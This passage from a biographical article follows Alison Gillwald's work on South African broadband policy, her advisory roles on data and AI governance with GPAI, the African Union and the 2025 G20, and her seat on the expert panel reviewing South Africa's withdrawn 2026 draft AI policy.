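While running RIA, Gillwald also taught at the University of Cape Town (UCT). By about 2009 she was running an executive course on ICT policy and regulation, in the business school's programme on infrastructure reform and regulation. She became an adjunct professor at the business school, and later at what is now the Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance. There she runs a doctoral programme on the digital economy and society, which LIRNEasia, an Asian policy research organisation, describes as interdisciplinary. She told Stones that South Africa had a "terrible dearth of PhD graduates" and needed more "policy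 intellectuals".

### SA Connect

By 2012 Gillwald had plenty of evidence but doubted that her own government was using it. She told Stones that good ideas came up at conferences and in white papers but were then ignored, and that people listened to her more abroad than at home. She joked that she sometimes felt like giving up and going farming. Without good data, she said, a government could end up subsidising internet access for schools that were already connected.

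Gillwald had her best opportunity to influence policy the next year, when she gave the communications ministry technical assistance as the government rewrote its 2010 draft broadband policy. *Monitoring South Africa Connect*, an RIA presentation (Khan, 2015), listed what was missing from the draft, including the regulator's role, measures to increase demand and a clear division of responsibilities. The minister, Yunus Carrim, published the final policy, known as SA Connect, in December 2013.

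The policy used RIA's 2012 survey as the baseline for its main target. Its explanation of why reform had failed largely matched Gillwald's, and it proposed looking into wholesale networks that any provider could use on equal terms. It is not clear which parts came from her, and other researchers had reached similar conclusions.

Under the ambitious targets, half the population would have broadband at 5 megabits per second (Mbps) by 2016, and 90% by 2020. By 2030 everyone would have at least 10 Mbps and 80% would have 100 Mbps. Every school and health facility would have at least 10 Mbps by 2020, although only 25% of schools and 13% of health facilities had any connection in 2013. Broadband would cost no more than 2.5% of average monthly income by 2020.

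The policy provided for a council of outside experts to advise the minister. Carrim launched the National Broadband Advisory Council on 4 March 2014, with Sibusiso Sibisi, head of the state's main scientific research council, as chair and Gillwald as deputy. The University of Cape Town dates her appointment to 2013. Two months after the launch, President Jacob Zuma split the communications ministry in two, and the council came under a new minister, Siyabonga Cwele. By December 2014 Gillwald was "bleak and depressed" about the sector, according to Brainstorm's *Light at the end of the tunnel* (2014).

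The council did not meet in 2015. Gillwald and Sibisi proposed disbanding it and moving its work to a new forum that the minister had set up. The department did not respond, and they resigned that December. In Engineering News' *Tech experts quit govt broadband council*, Gillwald said the department had gone ahead with broadband "without reference to it at all". She also said Cwele had never been available to meet the council. In a reply to a parliamentary question, published by the People's Assembly, Cwele said he had met Sibisi in August 2015 and was reviewing the council's role. But he confirmed that it had no specific role in the meantime, which largely supports her complaint. The department later told ITWeb that it planned to revive the council.

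The rollout was slow. The first phase connected about 970 government sites in eight rural districts. The government did not announce the R3 billion for the second phase until 2023, three years after every school and clinic was supposed to have broadband. That November, the department cut its household target for the year from 1.9 million to 882,000, Mzekandaba (2023) reported in *SA Connect sets lower target for second phase*. Some of the household work went to Broadband Infraco, the state company whose creation Gillwald had criticised.

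By the February 2026 budget, the second phase had connected 6,343 government sites, compared with 8,120 in a revised plan. *Budget 2026* (Mzekandaba, 2026) also quotes the Treasury's figure of 32,055 community Wi-Fi hotspots "providing coverage to" an estimated 5.6 million households. Five months earlier, according to the Parliament of South Africa, the chair of its communications committee had spoken of just over 3,000 hotspots serving four million people. The Treasury's household figure is an estimate of coverage, so it doesn't show how many people use the hotspots or can afford a device to connect to them.

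According to RIA's figures, the share of South Africans online rose from 33.7% in 2012 to 70% in 2022, still well short of the 90% planned for 2020. SA Connect can't have contributed much to the increase, since it had connected fewer than 1,000 sites before its second phase. Most of the growth probably came from commercial mobile networks and cheaper smartphones.

RIA's evidence therefore affected what the government wrote more than what it built. It may also have had more influence on how other organisations measure access. Gillwald served on an international group developing standard indicators of gender inequality in ICT, and LIRNEasia says the group drew extensively on RIA's statistics.

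### The change of leadership

In January 2025 Research ICT Africa announced that Pria Chetty, a specialist in technology law and digital policy, would succeed Gillwald. In *RIA welcomes Pria Chetty as Executive Director Designate*, Gillwald described the organisation as the work of "dozens of people across the continent over 20 years". She said her successor did not have to be "a digital policy guru" but did have to be "an Africanist and a humanist".

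The two worked together for six months, and Chetty took over on 1 July 2025. Gillwald gave up all her executive duties and became a distinguished fellow, an advisory role in which she continued to represent RIA in G20-related work. The University of Cape Town and LIRNEasia still list her as executive director in their online biographies.

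## Advising on internet, data and AI governance, 2013 to 2026

### ICANN and a Canadian think tank

While she ran Research ICT Africa, Gillwald advised international organisations, first on the internet and later on data and AI. One was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the names and addresses that computers use to find each other online. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in its decisions, an arrangement called "multistakeholder" governance.

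According to Gillwald's Research ICT Africa biography, ICANN's president appointed her to a four-member "Multistakeholder Committee" to improve this participation after the IANA transition, in which the US government gave up its oversight of the naming system. This was probably the panel on multistakeholder innovation that ICANN set up in 2013. If so, the biography has the order wrong, because the transition happened in 2016.

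Gillwald also sits on the board of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that studies how countries jointly govern the economy and technology. Board members oversee the centre and don't usually write its research, so its publications are not a guide to her views.

### Data justice and algorithmic transparency

A group of governments launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to bring outside experts together on AI projects. Gillwald co-led two of these projects, the first on data justice and the second on algorithms in government.

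Data protection law is mostly about whether an organisation may use a particular person's data. Data justice also covers who appears in the data, who controls it and who gains from it. Suppose a health department uses mobile phone records to decide where to build clinics. Stronger privacy rights would not help people without phones, because they don't appear in the records. Their villages will look emptier than they are and may get fewer clinics, even if the department handles every record lawfully.

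The GPAI project, which worked with researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, organised the subject under six headings: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. It produced separate guides for policymakers, software developers and affected communities. The idea followed naturally from RIA's surveys, in which RIA had for years counted people missing from the operators' figures. According to Gillwald's biography for the Internet Governance Forum, *Alison Gillwald*, UN Women commissioned her to write a background paper on RIA's work on digital inequality and "data injustice".

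The second project was about software that governments use to help make decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit or whose tax return to audit. People can't challenge the software's role in a decision if they don't know it was involved. Algorithmic transparency means telling them that the system exists, what it is for, and enough about how it works for them to contest the result. The project's 2024 report reviewed the tools that governments use for this, including public registers of algorithms. Registers that agencies fill in voluntarily can easily miss the systems that matter most.

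It is hard to say how much of either project was Gillwald's own work, because she shared the leadership of both and her biographies don't separate her contribution from her colleagues'.

### The African Union Data Policy Framework

Gillwald led the Research ICT Africa team that gave the African Union (AU) Commission technical assistance on the AU Data Policy Framework. According to her Tech Policy Press biography, the team also helped with the implementation plan and a tool for countries to assess their own capacity.

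The AU's member states endorsed the framework in 2022. It is guidance for governments writing their own laws, so the AU cannot enforce it. Many African countries already had data protection laws, or were drafting them, but the framework treats data more broadly, as something an economy needs in order to develop. Its main recommendations are that governments should:

- protect personal data through independent regulators with enough money and staff to do the job;
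- make public data easier to reuse, with common standards so that different systems can exchange it;
- coordinate data policy with competition, trade and tax policy, because a few large companies hold much of the valuable data;
- build the foundations that a data economy needs, including broadband, digital identity and skills;
- bring their laws closer together so that data can move safely between African countries.

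The framework also supports data sovereignty, the principle that African countries should be able to govern their own data. This can conflict with the last recommendation, since a government can cite sovereignty as a reason to keep data within its borders. To address this, the framework recommends that countries build the capacity to manage their data together, because most African markets are too small to bargain with large technology companies alone. Gillwald's own research on South Africa is a fairly good reason to doubt that governments will do this.

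### Her view of AI

In June 2025, days before she handed over RIA, Gillwald moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting. Her argument is clear enough despite the rough captions in IGF's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025).

International debates about data rely heavily on individual rights, especially privacy, and Gillwald thought they paid too little attention to "collective and systemic harms". Her starting point was that in Africa, where more than half the population is offline, the harm comes primarily from being left out. AI could widen existing inequalities, and the countries it would most affect often had little say in the forums that discussed it.

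Gillwald argued that more infrastructure would not be enough, because RIA's surveys had shown that the main constraints were now on the demand side. She also thought that people living on "tiny bits of data" were not really included until they could carry out transactions and use the internet productively.

She applied this to "digital public infrastructure" (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), which India had put on the agenda of the G20 group of large economies. She said the vast majority of people would be unable to use these systems if governments simply rolled them out now. She wanted governments to judge the systems by the public value they created and allocate resources accordingly.

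The session came closest to disagreement over data crossing borders. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a Canadian non-profit that co-organised the session, spoke first. She worried that countries were increasingly insisting on local data centres and local rules, often at the expense of an open internet. She wanted Canada, then chair of the G7, to lead work on "data free flow with trust", an approach that lets data move between countries under shared safeguards, and to base those safeguards on international human rights law.

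Gillwald replied that free flow under present conditions would not be "equitably trustworthy". She said the AU's policies were concerned with redistribution and justice, and that governments needed ways to correct uneven harms and opportunities. She also said that 70% of traffic left the continent and only 30% came in. She gave no source, and traffic volumes are a poor guide to who profits from data.

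The two positions are compatible up to a point, since Gillwald didn't ask for data to stay in Africa. But she was less specific about what should replace the current arrangement. She mentioned policy papers on regulating access to computing power, and called for training not only data scientists and programmers but also regulators, who would have to deal with new problems and work together more closely. Her call for training goes back to her reasons for founding the LINK Centre. It is also the easiest of her proposals to act on, because a government can train its regulators without waiting for an international agreement.

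A doctoral student who had worked in IT for 30 years saw large gaps between high-level policy and practice, and asked how to reach the people who would carry these policies out. Gillwald, who was moderating, passed the question to the panel. Alison O'Beirne, a Canadian official, said governments could see which ideas appealed to outside groups and find partners among those groups to implement them.

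The organisers adopted Gillwald's point about free flow almost unchanged in their written report on the session, which the IGF also published. This is weak evidence that she persuaded those present, because she had helped organise the session and the rapporteur was a colleague from RIA.

### The G20 in 2025

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025, after Indonesia, India and Brazil. Gillwald had already worked on Brazil's presidency. She led the RIA team that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, commissioned to write a position paper on information integrity, which covers problems such as disinformation. She also led the digital inclusion track of Brazil's T20, the group of think tanks that sends recommendations to G20 governments. At the IGF session, the Brazilian official Eugênio Garcia said that Brazil had been the first to raise information integrity in the G20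 and that ministers had agreed on a text about it.

In 2025 she advised the South African government on its Digital Economy Working Group and its task force on AI, data governance and innovation. She also co-chaired the T20's task force on digital transformation, so she was working both with the government and in a group that is supposed to advise governments from outside. She told the IGF session that the T20's agenda "very much shadows" the G20's. It covered digital inclusion, digital public infrastructure and AI, and data was part of all three. She also said that data had come up so often during Brazil's presidency that the T20 and the civil society group had proposed a "D20" for it.

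As a "knowledge partner", RIA supplied research and drafting to the G20 presidency. *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* describes RIA as the only knowledge partner from Africa. That can't be right, because the task force also thanked the University of Pretoria and the African Development Bank as knowledge partners. In its biography of Gillwald, RIA claims more narrowly that it was the only African partner working across every priority area. The British foreign ministry and Canada's IDRC paid for the work, so two other G20 governments were funding advice to the presidency.

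The AI task force met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025 and issued a chair's statement, published in the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). A chair's statement records a meeting and, unlike a declaration, does not need every member's agreement. The table compares the task force's statement with what Gillwald and RIA had raised.

| Subject | Raised by Gillwald or RIA | In the chair's statement |
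|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Gillwald wanted ways to correct the unequal effects of data flows | Called data governance imperative for equitable AI, and "noted" an annex on priorities by RIA, the AU and a UN office |
| Computing power | Gillwald pointed to T20 papers on regulating access | Promised to promote access in Africa, with voluntary contributions |
| Local languages | RIA wanted access to data for building language models | Called good datasets in local and indigenous languages essential |
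| Labour and environment | RIA raised mining, data labelling, and data centres' use of energy and water | Did not mention them |
| Information integrity | Gillwald regretted its removal from the formal agenda | Expressed concern, and recorded that "some" members attended a workshop on deepfakes |

Data governance was the clearest success. RIA co-wrote the annex, and the workshop summary attached to the statement encourages technology companies to contribute to AI development in countries "where they extract data value". But governments committed to little. The "AI for Africa Initiative", which the AU developed with the presidency, is a voluntary platform, and the statement affirms each country's right to regulate AI as it chooses.

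RIA was disappointed. It said that South Africa had widened a narrow G20 discussion of privacy and security to cover the whole process of making and using AI, but that "key G20 Member States", which it did not name, had not supported the agenda, leaving "a collapsed compromise". RIA referred to both progress and "missed opportunities", and said the failure to reach consensus was especially worrying because a handful of companies in only two countries were driving AI development. It wanted the work to continue outside the G20, through the UN and the AU.

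This was RIA's judgement as an organisation, though Gillwald had led its G20 work. RIA had also helped to write the agenda it was assessing. It is reasonable to blame the members for failing to agree, but a broader agenda also gives each of them more to object to. Gillwald had said in June that South Africa had already had to scale back its goals.

### South Africa's AI policy

Gillwald's most recent appointment resulted from an embarrassment for the South African government. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an "AI Insurance Superfund". Stafford Masie, a technology investor, argued that it put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure and risked "regulating away"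 South Africa's part in the AI economy.

The news website News24 then discovered that some of the research cited in the draft did not exist. TechCentral reported that at least six of the 67 references were false, and editors of three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles credited to them. Someone had used a generative AI tool in the drafting, and nobody had checked the results. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, quoted him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a notice of 12 June made it official, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially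 retracted* (2026).

In May Malatsi announced a panel of seven experts to review the policy. The appointments took effect on 1 May, according to CSIR (2026), the state research council, which employs one of the members. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at Wits, chairs the panel. The other members are Gillwald, the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, the lawyers Heather Irvine and Lufuno Tshikalange, Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission and the cybersecurity specialist Jabu Mtsweni.

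Some news reports described the panel as rebuilding the policy, but its job is to advise. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, reported what officials told Parliament on 26 May. The panel makes recommendations to the minister, and a team in the department redrafts the document. The panel has five tasks:

- Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence were sound.
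- Identify what to revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
- Recommend real, published sources to replace the false ones.
- Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
- Review the new draft and give a final opinion on whether it reflects the panel's recommendations.

The third task is a little odd, because finding a genuine source for a position a department has already settled on does not make the policy evidence-based. Malatsi told MPs that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the scandal, which suggests that he expected to keep much of it. The first two tasks do allow the panel to challenge the substance.

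The last task gives the panel some leverage, because if a minister ignored its advice, there would be an expert opinion on file recording that. This would matter much more if the opinion were public, but the published mandate does not require publication. Gillwald had spent years criticising how much power communications ministers kept for themselves, and had resigned from the broadband council after the department stopped consulting it. The new panel's job is more clearly defined than that council's was, but the minister still decides what to do with its advice.

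By late July the department had changed its approach. The government would now provide guidelines, and individual sectors would write their own AI strategies (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). This would give existing institutions more of the work, which makes Gillwald's point about training regulators more pressing. No public record shows whether she or the panel recommended the change, or what else she has argued on the panel.

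The timetable has also slipped. In May the department planned to take the new draft to cabinet by November 2026, publish it for comment in January 2027 and finish by the end of the financial year in March. By September, Malatsi's target for reaching cabinet was March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The public can comment only after that. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) gives March as the earliest date for cabinet approval, while *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives it as the latest date for the draft to go before cabinet.

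MPs have also had trouble following the work. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that the officials rewriting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act. Rosman discussed the redraft in a TechCentral interview on 4 December, *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), but the department has not announced whether the team met its 30 November deadline.
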